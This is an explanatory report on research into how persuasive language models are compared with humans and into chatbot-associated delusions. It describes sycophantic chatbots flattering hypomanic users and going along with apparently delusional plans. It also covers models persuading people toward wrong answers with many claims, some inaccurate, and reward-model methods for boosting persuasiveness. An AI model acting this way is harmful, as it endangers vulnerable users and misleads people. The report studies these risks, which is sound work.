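# How persuasive and manipulative language models are, and whether chatbots cause delusions

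## What persuasion, manipulation, delusion and psychosis mean, and how each is measured

A large language model is a program trained on enormous amounts of text to continue a passage with likely words. A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude is a language model set up to hold a conversation. People use chatbots to write, look things up, and talk through their health, relationships and ideas about the world.

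Political scientists and psychologists who study how chatbots affect people's beliefs mostly run experiments in which a model tries to change someone's mind. Psychiatrists have mostly come to the subject through reports of people who lost touch with reality over weeks or months of talking to a chatbot. The two groups share some vocabulary but measure very different things.

### Persuasion, manipulation and sycophancy

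Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether fair or unfair. Manipulation is a narrower term for influence that works by deceiving people, exploiting a weakness or bypassing their judgment. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy.

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he wants to put his savings into a friend's restaurant. If the chatbot talks him out of it by explaining how thin restaurant margins are and asking what he would live on if the place closed, it has persuaded him. If it warns him, with no basis, that the offer ends tonight and that his friend will never forgive a refusal, it is manipulating him. If it congratulates him on his rare instinct for business when he has shown no sign of one, it is being sycophantic. The sycophantic reply doesn't change his mind, though it may make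 him a little surer of himself.

In the editorial *Chatbots and delusions*, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University, described opening a free ChatGPT account and pretending to be at least hypomanic (hypomania is a mild form of mania, a state of abnormally raised mood and energy). One reply included the line "You've got the energy, the vision, and now a sounding board." The conversation later produced a sales pitch for a cryptocurrency whose value would follow the planets. Østergaard acknowledged that this was a single exchange and that he may have led the chatbot on, so it illustrates sycophancy but doesn't show how common it is.

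Chatbots agree with and flatter users partly because of a stage of training called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate the model's responses, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what the raters liked. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which raters preferred answers that matched their own beliefs, whether or not those answers were accurate. An answer may therefore get a high rating because it is right or only because it is agreeable, and the training rewards both. *A Journey into “AI Psychosis”*, from the McGill Office for Science and Society, puts more weight on commercial motives, saying that companies want people to keep using their products and have nudged their chatbots towards agreement. Both explanations may be true, but training on ratings could produce a flattering model even if the company didn't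 want one.

Researchers often measure sycophancy by asking a model a question with a known answer, having a simulated user insist on a wrong answer, and counting how often the model accepts it. Manipulation is harder to measure because someone has to judge whether a reply deceives or exploits the user, and reasonable judges can disagree.

### How a persuasion experiment works

Researchers usually recruit paid participants online and first ask each one for an opinion. A participant might rate agreement with "the government should build more nuclear power stations" from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns participants to groups. Each person in the treated group chats with a model instructed to argue for nuclear power. Afterwards everyone answers the question again.

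Random assignment lets researchers draw conclusions about cause. People who choose to discuss nuclear power with a chatbot probably differ in many ways from people who do not, so comparing the two groups would mix those differences with the effect of the chat. When a computer assigns people at random, the groups differ beforehand only by chance, and in a large study those differences mostly even out.

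The measured effect also depends on what the comparison group does. If its members do nothing, the treated group differs from them both in getting arguments for nuclear power and in spending ten minutes chatting with an AI. Better designs therefore use an active control, a comparison group that also chats with an AI, but about something irrelevant to the outcome, such as whether cats make better pets than dogs. Any difference between the groups then comes from the arguments.

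Asking for people's opinions beforehand makes the estimate more precise, because researchers can account for where each person started. But it may also lead some people to stick to the number they gave a few minutes earlier, because they like to appear consistent.

In an invented example, both groups start with an average of 50. After the conversation, the treated group averages 58 and the control group 51. The treated group rose by 8 points, but the control group's rise shows that 1 of those points would have happened anyway. The effect is therefore the difference between 58 and 51, or 7 percentage points.

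Researchers also measure effects on behaviour in percentage points. If 27% of the treated group and 20% of the control group sign a petition, the effect is 7 percentage points, though it can also be reported as a 35% increase in signatures. An average shift of 7 points on an opinion scale doesn't show how many people changed their minds. Everyone may have moved by 7 points, or one person in ten may have moved by 70 and the rest not at all.

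Percentage points are easy to read but hard to compare across studies, since one study may use a scale from 0 to 100 and another a scale from 1 to 7. Researchers therefore divide the effect by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. If the standard deviation in the nuclear power study is 25 points, the effect is 7 ÷ 25 = 0.28 SD. A shift of 0.42 on a 7-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5 is also an effect of 0.28 SD.

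By a common rule of thumb in psychology, 0.2 SD is a small effect and 0.5 SD a medium one. If opinions follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.28 SD means that the average person in the treated group now supports nuclear power more strongly than about 61% of the control group, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

### Psychosis and delusion

*Understanding Psychosis*, a guide from the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), describes psychosis as a collection of symptoms that involve some loss of contact with reality. The main symptoms are delusions, hallucinations (seeing or hearing things that are not there) and disorganised thinking, which shows in incoherent speech. Psychosis can occur in many illnesses, including schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, and drugs can also bring it on. It often begins between the late teens and the mid-20s. Clinicians call a person's first experience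 of psychosis first-episode psychosis. NIMH estimates that between 15 and 100 people in every 100,000 develop psychosis each year.

The DSM-5-TR, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, defines a delusion as a fixed belief that does not change in light of conflicting evidence. The World Health Organization's equivalent, the ICD-11, adds that the belief must not be normal in the person's culture.

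Many people would add that the belief must be false, as the glossary of the earlier DSM-5 did. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science records the objection that somebody might form and hold a belief in exactly the way that people hold delusions, and the belief might happen to be true. For example, a man who is certain, without evidence, that his wife is unfaithful would still be unwell if she later had an affair.

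In the clinic, the content of a belief is a poor guide to whether it is delusional. In *Delusions, Conspiracies, and False Beliefs* (2026), Joseph Pierre, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, notes that many beliefs cannot be proved false, that plausibility depends on one's worldview, and that psychiatrists often disagree when they rate how bizarre a belief is. He looks instead at how a person holds the belief: how sure they are of it (conviction), how much of their thinking it takes up (preoccupation), how emotionally invested they are in it, and whether they act on it. Many people who say they believe in angels or aliens rarely think about them, do nothing about them, and admit when pressed that they are not certain, so Pierre would not call their belief delusional.

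Pierre's interviewer raised the difficulty that someone can hold a false belief with conviction, and act on it, without being psychotic. In 2016 a man drove from North Carolina to a pizzeria in Washington, DC, and fired shots there because he believed a conspiracy theory about a paedophile ring on the premises. As far as anyone knows, he was not psychotic. Pierre replied that delusions tend to be about the believer ("they are spying on me"), while conspiracy theories are about the world. Conspiracy theories also spread easily, whereas a person with schizophrenia is usually the only one who holds the belief. Being alone with a belief may become a less useful sign of delusion when the believer has a chatbot that agrees.

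The Peters Delusions Inventory measures how prone members of the general public are to delusions. Its 21 questions include whether they ever feel that something in a magazine or on television was meant especially for them. For each yes, they rate the belief from 1 to 5 for distress, preoccupation and conviction. *Conspiracy theory and cognitive style* gives the ends of the preoccupation scale as "hardly ever think about it" and "think about it all the time", and those of the conviction scale as "don't believe it's true" and "believe it is absolutely true". The inventory cannot by itself diagnose anyone.

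Researchers can measure an existing delusion with the Psychotic Symptom Rating Scales. *Relating latent factors of reasoning, affect, and cognition to the delusional experience* describes a version in which participants sum up their belief in a sentence and answer six questions about it, each scored from 0 to 4. The questions cover preoccupation, distress, conviction and how much the belief disrupts the person's life.

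*The neurobiology of schizotypy* distinguishes clinical delusions from harmless odd beliefs mainly by how much distress they cause, rather than by conviction and preoccupation. That criterion may not suit the chatbot cases. Au Yeung and colleagues note that the delusions in those reports are more often grandiose than persecutory, and a man who thinks he has discovered the secret of the universe may be happy rather than distressed.

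### Where "AI psychosis" comes from

In August 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, Østergaard suggested in a *Schizophrenia Bulletin* editorial that chatbots might trigger or worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) summarises his reasons, which were that the conversations seem real and that the technology is obscure enough to leave room for paranoia. He had no cases to report, and Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* quotes him calling the idea a "gut feeling" that he had after trying the chatbots himself.

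He has since proposed a more definite mechanism. A vulnerable user mentions a slightly odd idea and the chatbot supports it. The user comes back with a bolder version, which the chatbot also supports, and after enough rounds the idea may become a delusion. A long exchange in which a user and a chatbot build up a false belief together is a delusional spiral.

The editorial supplied the idea, but the popular name came later. *Over-Defined, Under-Operationalized* (Chereches, 2026), a review of how different disciplines use the concept, dates the naming to the middle and end of 2025, by which time the press was reporting cases and using labels such as "ChatGPT psychosis". In popular use, "AI psychosis" covers any psychotic symptoms that begin or worsen with chatbot use, but it is not a diagnosis. The review found no agreed case definition, validated screening questionnaire or diagnostic criteria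 for any version of it, so two studies of "AI psychosis" may be counting different things. Some researchers prefer "AI-associated delusions" because the reports seldom mention hallucinations or disorganised thinking.

### Four roles a chatbot can have

*Beyond artificial intelligence psychosis* (Flathers, Roux and Torous, 2026) sorts cases by what the chatbot contributed.

| Role | What the chatbot does | A case that fits |
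|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | Sets off symptoms in a previously healthy person | A father's question about pi led to more than 300 hours of chatting and delusions about mathematical formulas that alter reality |
| Amplifier | Strengthens symptoms that the person already has | An Australian woman's early psychotic symptoms worsened when a chatbot validated her distorted beliefs |
| Co-author | Helps to write a harmful story, which the user may act on | A man broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow after his AI companion encouraged an assassination plan |
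| Object | Is what the delusion is about | A Florida man's grief at losing his ChatGPT persona ended in a fatal encounter with police |

In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?*, Torous gives the Windsor Castle case as an example of the co-author role. This report matched the other three cases to roles using the roles' definitions. Torous also gives examples that distinguish the object role from the amplifier role. If someone who is developing schizophrenia comes to believe that a chatbot has supernatural powers, the chatbot is the object of the delusion, and taking it away would probably not stop the illness. If someone with a well-managed mental illness stays up every night in a pretend romance with a chatbot, sleeps less and stops seeing friends, the chatbot is an amplifier, and taking it away might help a good deal.

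When most people hear "AI psychosis", they think of the chatbot as a catalyst, meaning that the person would have stayed well without it. This role is the hardest to establish, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the same person without the chatbot. Press reports also often leave out the family history that would help a doctor guess whether the person would have become ill anyway.

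Psychiatrists have long met patients with delusions about technology, such as the belief that the radio or television is talking to them. The device has the object role in these delusions. Torous can truthfully tell such a patient that a television does not talk to its viewers, but a chatbot does answer its users and can keep answering for thousands of messages.

### Two different worries

When someone instructs a model to persuade, they choose the goal, such as winning votes for a campaign or sales for a company. The belief comes from outside the user, and the worry is that the model will be good at getting the user to adopt it. In a delusional spiral, the belief usually starts with the user, and nobody asked the model to promote it.

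The McGill article describes a test in which researchers, posing as a user, told Gemini about repeating numbers and a faint signal at night. They then said they were going to the top of a tall building to share their message with the world. No one had instructed Gemini to encourage delusions, but it went along with the plan and wished them "profound clarity, inspiration".

Concerns about persuasion and delusion overlap where people become too confident in a belief. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a case report, cites research in which chatbots were as persuasive as humans, and other research in which sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and made them overconfident. The conviction scale also measures excess confidence. But overconfidence in a political opinion is far from psychosis, and finding it in an experiment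 does not show that anyone became psychotic.

Researchers also cannot adapt the usual persuasion experiment to measure psychosis instead of opinions, because it would be unethical to give vulnerable people a chatbot in the hope of making them ill. Østergaard has called for experiments that track volunteers' thoughts, mood and brain activity, which could test the proposed mechanism without waiting for anyone to fall ill.

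Psychosis is also rare, which makes an effect on it hard to detect. At NIMH's rates, between one and five people in a group of 5,000 would develop psychosis within a year if chatbots had no effect. A trial of that size can detect a shift of a few points in opinion, but it could easily miss a doubling in the rate of psychosis.

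## Experiments that pit language models against human persuaders

A chatbot that shifts people's opinion of a policy by 8 points may be unusually persuasive, or a stranger might do as well with ten minutes and a few decent arguments. To find out, researchers add another treatment group, in which a human does the persuading, and compare the two effects.

Until about mid-2025, these experiments usually found language models and humans about equally persuasive. Two large projects in 2026 found newer models clearly more persuasive than humans, even professional persuaders. The models had improved, but the experiments had changed too, and some of the early results look different after accounting for how much each side could write.

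### Debates and quizzes

In the earliest comparisons, participants read one short text by a person or a model, could not reply, and then gave their opinion. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) reviews several such tests, in which GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, did about as well as ordinary people hired online. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (2025) reports a test with 4,955 people in which messages by GPT-4, the successor to GPT-3, rivalled those of human persuasion experts and beat them on some issues.

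Salvi and colleagues tested persuasion in live debates. Between December 2023 and February 2024, they paired American participants with either another participant or GPT-4 and gave each pair a question to debate, such as whether the penny should stay in circulation. They assigned sides at random. The debaters had four minutes to open, three to rebut and three to conclude. In some debates, one debater saw basic facts about the opponent, including age, gender, education and political affiliation.

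The published version, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), covers 900 participants. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The abstract also gives the same result as an 81.2% increase in the odds that a participant would agree more with the opponent afterwards. Odds of 1.812 to 1 are equivalent to a probability of 1.812 ÷ 2.812, or 64.4%.

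Without personal data, GPT-4 was not clearly more persuasive than human debaters. In the working paper, which had 820 participants, its odds of persuading an opponent were 21% higher than theirs, but the margin of error ran from 17% lower to 77% higher. Human debaters given the same personal data did no better than those without it, though they had only minutes to use it. Participants recognised the AI in about three out of four debates.

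The human persuaders had reasons to underperform. Salvi and colleagues paid them a flat £2.50 whether they won or lost, and many had to defend a position they did not hold, though the team found no effect of this. But GPT-4 was also at a disadvantage, because its instructions limited it to one or two sentences at each stage, so it wrote less than the people did.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave participants a ten-question quiz with two possible answers to each question, and paid them for correct answers. A persuader chatted with them during the quiz and argued for the correct answer on some questions and the wrong one on others, chosen at random. To motivate the human persuaders, the researchers paid them whenever the quiz taker chose the answer they were arguing for. The study had 354 quiz takers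 with a human persuader, 354 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 180 who worked alone.

| Who the quiz taker dealt with | Correct when the persuader pushed the right answer | Correct when the persuader pushed the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Nobody | 70.2% | 70.2% |

Claude was more persuasive than humans at steering quiz takers toward both right and wrong answers. Its wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 15.1 points, about twice the 7.8-point drop from human deceivers. Its lead over humans was larger in deception, perhaps partly because accuracy had more room to fall than to rise. People who already get 70% right can gain at most 30 points from good advice but can lose up to 70 from bad advice.

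The result did not fully carry over to a second model. In a follow-up with the Chinese model DeepSeek v3, quiz takers went along with the model 62.6% of the time and with humans 59.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. DeepSeek was significantly more persuasive than humans only when it argued for wrong answers. Liu and colleagues also reused the human persuaders from the first study, so quiz takers in this comparison were not randomly assigned to a model or a human.

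Claude's lead over the human persuaders also shrank during the quiz. It started at about 13 points and fell by roughly a point with each question. Nearly all of the decline came on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. Quiz takers who stayed confident in a correct answer while Claude argued against it followed Claude less from then on, but they did not respond this way to human persuaders.

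People may need a way to check advice before they become wary of it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed five reasoning questions in turn with an adviser. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a consistently right model 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. When they did not see it, they followed the wrong model 48% of the time and the right one 38%. In the last experiment, which also showed the correct answers, people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. A voter who discusses immigration with a chatbot isn't shown correct answers afterward, so the fading in the quiz may be a poor guide to politics.

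### Why the pooled result was a draw

The largest early comparison, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), tested chatbots against videos rather than human conversation partners. Its two experiments involved 10,417 people. In the first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. The competing video was a three-minute clip of a teacher making the same case, which the researchers chose because it had worked well in earlier research.

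The chatbot moved support by 0.363 points on a five-point scale, and the video moved it by 0.349. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.206 for the chatbot and 0.196 for the video. The second experiment compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements on three issues. The advertisements did as well as the chatbot on one measure and slightly better on another.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, December 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total. It converted the results to a common scale, took a weighted average, and found no significant difference in persuasiveness between models and humans. Models led by an average of 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from −0.05 to 0.09.

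That average is correct for the studies it covers, but it is little guide to how persuasive a newer model would be in conversation. The search for studies ended on 22 May 2025. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven used single messages. The newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was tested in the experiments with videos, which supplied 8,411 of the participants, nearly half the total. One of the seven studies measured how effective people thought a message was, and Chen and colleagues point out that such ratings seldom track how much a message persuades people.

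The results also varied more than chance would explain. Hölbling and colleagues attributed about 76% of the variation between comparisons to real differences. When they tested factors such as the model or the format one at a time, none clearly explained the variation. A combined analysis found conversations more persuasive than single messages, by 0.49 SD, but it also ranked GPT-3 above GPT-4, which is hard to believe. The team warned that an analysis of several factors at once can easily fit noise when it has only 12 results to explain.

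A rerun shows how much the choice of studies matters. *AutoSynthesis* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026) tested a system of AI agents that carries out meta-analyses by itself on this question. The system chose eight studies, including five of the earlier seven, and found models ahead by 0.143 SD, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.23. One of the added studies should have been left out because it measured which messages people preferred, not which ones persuaded them. The system was also given a broader question, which allowed comparison with any text not written by a language model.

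The team, which includes two of the three people who did the original analysis, calls the two results similar because they are within 0.2 SD of each other. That is a generous standard for effects this small. One analysis found no difference between models and humans, and the other found the models modestly more persuasive.

### Newer models against campaign advertisements

Some of the researchers who had found language models about as persuasive as videos repeated the comparison with newer models. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people in experiments from August and November 2025. On immigration, conversations with the four models tested in August raised the share of participants who supported the policy by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a 30-to-60-second video. Each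 of the four had a larger effect than the video.

This is the study's only randomised comparison with a human message. The researchers planned another on the minimum wage, but a technical fault showed participants a blank page instead of the advertisement. They instead used the result from their 2025 study, adjusted for differences between the two samples, which gave 5.9 points for the advertisement compared with 13.6 for the models. The gap is wide, but the advertisement's figure comes from people recruited at another time. The November experiment had no human comparison.

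That later experiment is more useful for comparing models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect, at 18.7 points, followed by GPT-5 at 15.6 and Google's Gemini 3 at 14.7. xAI's Grok 4 came last at 11.8. The August experiment produced much the same order by company. In these experiments, the choice of model could matter about as much as the choice between a model and an advertisement.

Better models probably explain part of the change since the 2025 study, but the instructions also changed. The older chatbots worked from a detailed script drawn from doorstep canvassing, which told them to listen, build rapport and use simple language. The newer ones were either simply asked to persuade or told to use information. They also wrote far more, typically producing 614 words per conversation in August and 757 in November, compared with fewer than 300 in the 2025 study.

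### Debate champions and professional canvassers

Because a video can't respond to the viewer, even clearly outperforming one doesn't show how a model would do against a skilled person in live conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran the most demanding test so far, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Their four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as targets of persuasion. The paper first appeared in June 2026, and a revised version from November includes a follow-up survey.

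The first three experiments covered ten UK policy proposals. Participants each answered three questions about one proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted by text for a median of 14 minutes, and then answered the questions again. Their chat partner was a human persuader, an AI persuader or, in the active control group, an AI that discussed a neutral topic. Participants did not know whether they were chatting with a human or an AI.

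The AI persuaders were recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The researchers told them to rely on information. That approach had worked best in an earlier experiment with nearly 77,000 people, described in the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025).

The team assembled five types of human persuader. The experts among them could choose their issues and research them in advance, and they competed for £1,000 bonuses.

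| Human persuaders | Selection, preparation and pay | AI's lead, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | Recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | Winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, which also served as their practice; tiered prizes | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | World championship competitors, with about five practice conversations each | 4.6 |
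| 43 coached elite debaters | Used a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A median of about 10,000 career conversations; £140 an hour, a week's notice of the issues and tiered prizes | 5.9 |

The AI moved opinion an average of 13.9 points more than the neutral chat did in the first two experiments, and the professional canvassers moved it 6.9 points more in the third. The canvassers were persuasive by ordinary standards, but the AI's effect was about twice as large.

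Skill helped the humans, since the debaters came closer to the AI than random laypeople did. But people within each class differed surprisingly little. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the standard deviation of persuaders' true effects within a class was about 0.7 points, and no individual did better than the AI. A campaign that searched for an exceptional person to match the AI would probably not find one, at least among people like these.

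The AI's 4.6-point lead over the elite debaters comes from pooling the experiments. Compared only with the AI conversations in their own experiment, the debaters were 6.0 points behind, and this is the more relevant figure for judging the coaching. The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI, review their past results and see what the AI would have written at important moments. Afterwards they trailed the AI conversations in the second experiment by 4.1 points. Coaching may have narrowed the gap by a point or two, but the two experiments also differed in other ways.

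### Speed, length and the number of claims

The second experiment also included a version of the AI designed to reply more slowly and briefly. The ordinary AI answered in under a second, with 294 words on average, while the uncoached debaters had taken about a minute and a half and averaged 54 words. The researchers delayed the modified AI's replies to match the debaters' timing and aimed for messages of 51 words.

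Holding a model to a word count turned out to be awkward, because some models kept writing too much and others too little. The team therefore reset the target every day, so that the average would come out right by the end:

today's target = (final target − share of sample collected × average so far) ÷ (1 − share of sample collected)

If half the conversations were done and a model had averaged 61 words a message, the next target would be (51 − 0.5 × 61) ÷ 0.5, or 41 words. The slowed AI ended up averaging 55 words.

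When limited to human length and speed, the AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the ordinary AI and about as persuasive as the coached champion debaters. The ordinary AI's lead over them came from being able to write five times as much in almost no time.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the extra writing matters because it contains more fact-checkable claims. They used an automated system to count these claims in each conversation, a measure they call claim density. The ordinary AI made about 37 claims and the slowed AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference in persuasive effect between humans and AI.

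Participants' ratings were consistent with this. Slowing the AI down lowered their ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned by nearly 12 points each. Their ratings of how understood they felt and how much they enjoyed themselves fell by only about half as much.

In 71% of their conversations, the human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than those that relied mainly on facts, and the AI outperformed them by 6.0 points.

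The evidence that length and speed together affect persuasion is stronger than the evidence that the number of claims does. The researchers set length and speed directly, whereas the link with claims is a correlation, and longer messages differ from shorter ones in many other ways. The number of claims did predict persuasion better than word count when both were in the same analysis. But nobody yet knows whether each claim adds a little, whether a longer list is more likely to include the one argument that suits a particular reader, or whether people take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

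The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims. Participants also seemed unable to tell when a persuader was being inaccurate. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one).

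Older results fit the idea that the amount of text matters. When GPT-4 was instructed to write only a sentence or two, it had no clear lead over human debaters unless it also had personal data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the paid persuaders in the quiz, but it wrote about 70 words per question while they wrote 14. Chatbots became more persuasive than campaign advertisements as their side of the conversation more than doubled in length. However, the models also improved over the same period, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of length.

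Other findings are less consistent across studies. Liu and colleagues traced part of Claude's advantage to words expressing total conviction, such as "absolutely" and "completely". Hackenburg and colleagues checked for this and found that their AI persuaders used fewer such words than the humans did. Chen, Kalla and Le gave half their chatbots the same instruction to use information, but this didn't make them more persuasive overall. It helped Claude and Grok but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0.

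They also had a model rate the tactics in 4,790 conversations. Using named sources and numbers was not associated with persuasion, and the best predictor of persuasion was urging people to do something, such as call their state representative. The two teams may both be right, since a model can make dozens of checkable claims without citing a source. But GPT-5's sharp drop suggests that telling a model to give a lot of information does not reliably make it more persuasive.

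### Donations, and opinions months later

People can change their opinion without giving anything up, so in the fourth experiment Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. They chose this charity because the human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for it between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves.

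Compared with a neutral chat, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, while talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave also gave more. Participants rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers, though people who have just been persuaded may rate everything about their partner more highly.

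The canvassers were well suited to the cause, but typing may have put them at a disadvantage because their work depends on talking. Participants were also giving pence from an unexpected bonus, which is easier than giving money from their own accounts, so the result may not hold for a monthly direct debit.

In September 2026 the researchers contacted everyone again. 2,782 people from the three opinion experiments answered the policy questions a second time, five to ten months after their conversations.

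| Persuader | Effect straight after the conversation | Effect 5 to 10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3) |
| Human | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (−1.1 to 1.9) |

At the follow-up, about a seventh of the AI's effect remained. The researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect, and the AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points. They found no lasting effect on donations from either the AI or the humans. Unlike the main experiments, the follow-up was not preregistered, but people who had talked to an AI were as likely to return for it as people who had talked to a human.

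It is unusual for a single chat to still affect someone's opinions most of a year later, and this makes it less likely that participants were only telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. But 1.9 points on a 100-point scale is a small effect. The chatbots in the 2025 video study had kept more than half their effect after five weeks, so much of the loss may happen after most experiments stop measuring. None of these experiments tested whether repeated conversations would restore the effect.

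### What the contests leave out

In the experiments with live experts, the rules of the chat may have favoured the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting so that the human persuaders could not use AI-written text. The persuaders also could not type while they waited for a reply. Both rules helped control the comparison, but they slowed people down, and the AI won largely by writing faster and writing more. A campaign worker with a file of prepared answers could send a 300-word message in seconds. The worker might still lose, because a prepared answer may not fit what the other person has just said, but the gap could be smaller than the researchers measured.

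The conversations also took place only in text. People may be more persuasive face to face, though Hackenburg and colleagues cite reasons to doubt it. Political messages are only slightly more persuasive on video than in writing, and in one experiment careful, non-judgemental listening did not increase the effect of a video conversation.

The persuaders and participants were strangers, whereas much real persuasion comes from friends, relatives or a family doctor, whom people listen to because of who they are. An AI that outperforms an unknown canvasser may not outperform a close relative. The experiments also left out other kinds of expert, such as experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians.

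Most participants did not know they were dealing with an AI, but there is only weak evidence that telling them would have made them harder to persuade. In their 2025 study, Chen and colleagues had some chatbots present themselves as human and others as AI, and both kinds were equally persuasive.

A bigger obstacle is getting people to have the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues paid about £12 an hour to participants who had chosen to take part. The AI's lead held in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined, but every subgroup consisted of people willing to spend a quarter of an hour discussing policy with a stranger, which most voters are not. When Chen and colleagues added the cost of recruiting an audience in 2025, they estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 for each voter it persuaded, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. They still judged ordinary campaigning much easier to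 expand, because a campaign can buy more advertising slots but has no simple way to get millions of people to chat with its bot.

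## What makes a model persuasive, and whether its claims need to be true

The AI persuaders in 2026 were instructed to rely on information. That instruction came from an earlier and much larger project, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, in which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied which features of a model make it persuasive.

The three experiments, run between December 2024 and May 2025, included 76,977 UK adults. Most participants discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, which ranged from very small free ones to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the control group had no persuasive conversation. Some participants only read a 200-word message written by the model. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading its message, and 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained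 a month later.

The researchers varied several things at once, so they could compare the gain from each on the same scale.

| What changed | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power used to train the model | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o (March 2025) instead of an older one (August 2024) | 3.5 |
| A reward model that picks the most persuasive reply, added to free models | 2.3 |
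| The same reward model, added to companies' finished models | 0.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

### Size and later training

The researchers measured a model's size by the computing power that went into its first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. Across all models, persuasiveness rose with the logarithm of that figure:

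gain in points = 1.59 × log₁₀(new computing power ÷ old computing power)

Training a model with ten times as much computing power adds 1.59 points to how far it moves opinion, and a hundred times as much adds about 3.2. The pattern was clear among free models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, but among the companies' finished models it was too weak to distinguish from chance. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points and GPT-4.5 by 10.5, though GPT-4.5 probably took about five times as much computing power to train.

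The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, yet their persuasiveness differed by more than the formula predicts for a hundredfold increase in size. Differences in later training, which shapes how a model behaves, probably explain the gap. However, the researchers couldn't see what OpenAI had changed, and they relied on outside estimates of the models' size.

They also tried to make models more persuasive. Training free models to imitate about 9,000 of the most successful conversations added only 0.3 points, which could be chance. Using a reward model worked better. This was a copy of GPT-4o that they had trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would move. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest.

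This addition raised the effect of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o. Many models of that size run on a laptop, so a persuasive chatbot doesn't have to come from a large company or have its safeguards. But building the reward model took tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants, which not everyone could afford. The gain was smaller for the companies' models, perhaps because their drafts were similar and left less to choose from.

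### Instructions, and how they link claims to persuasion

In each conversation, the model was given one of eight instructions at random. The basic instruction was only to be as persuasive as possible, while the others each specified a strategy, such as telling stories or showing that other people agree. The instruction to use facts and evidence had the largest effect, at 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the other person's views before arguing, was less effective than the basic instruction, although it has produced lasting changes in attitudes when human canvassers used it door to door.

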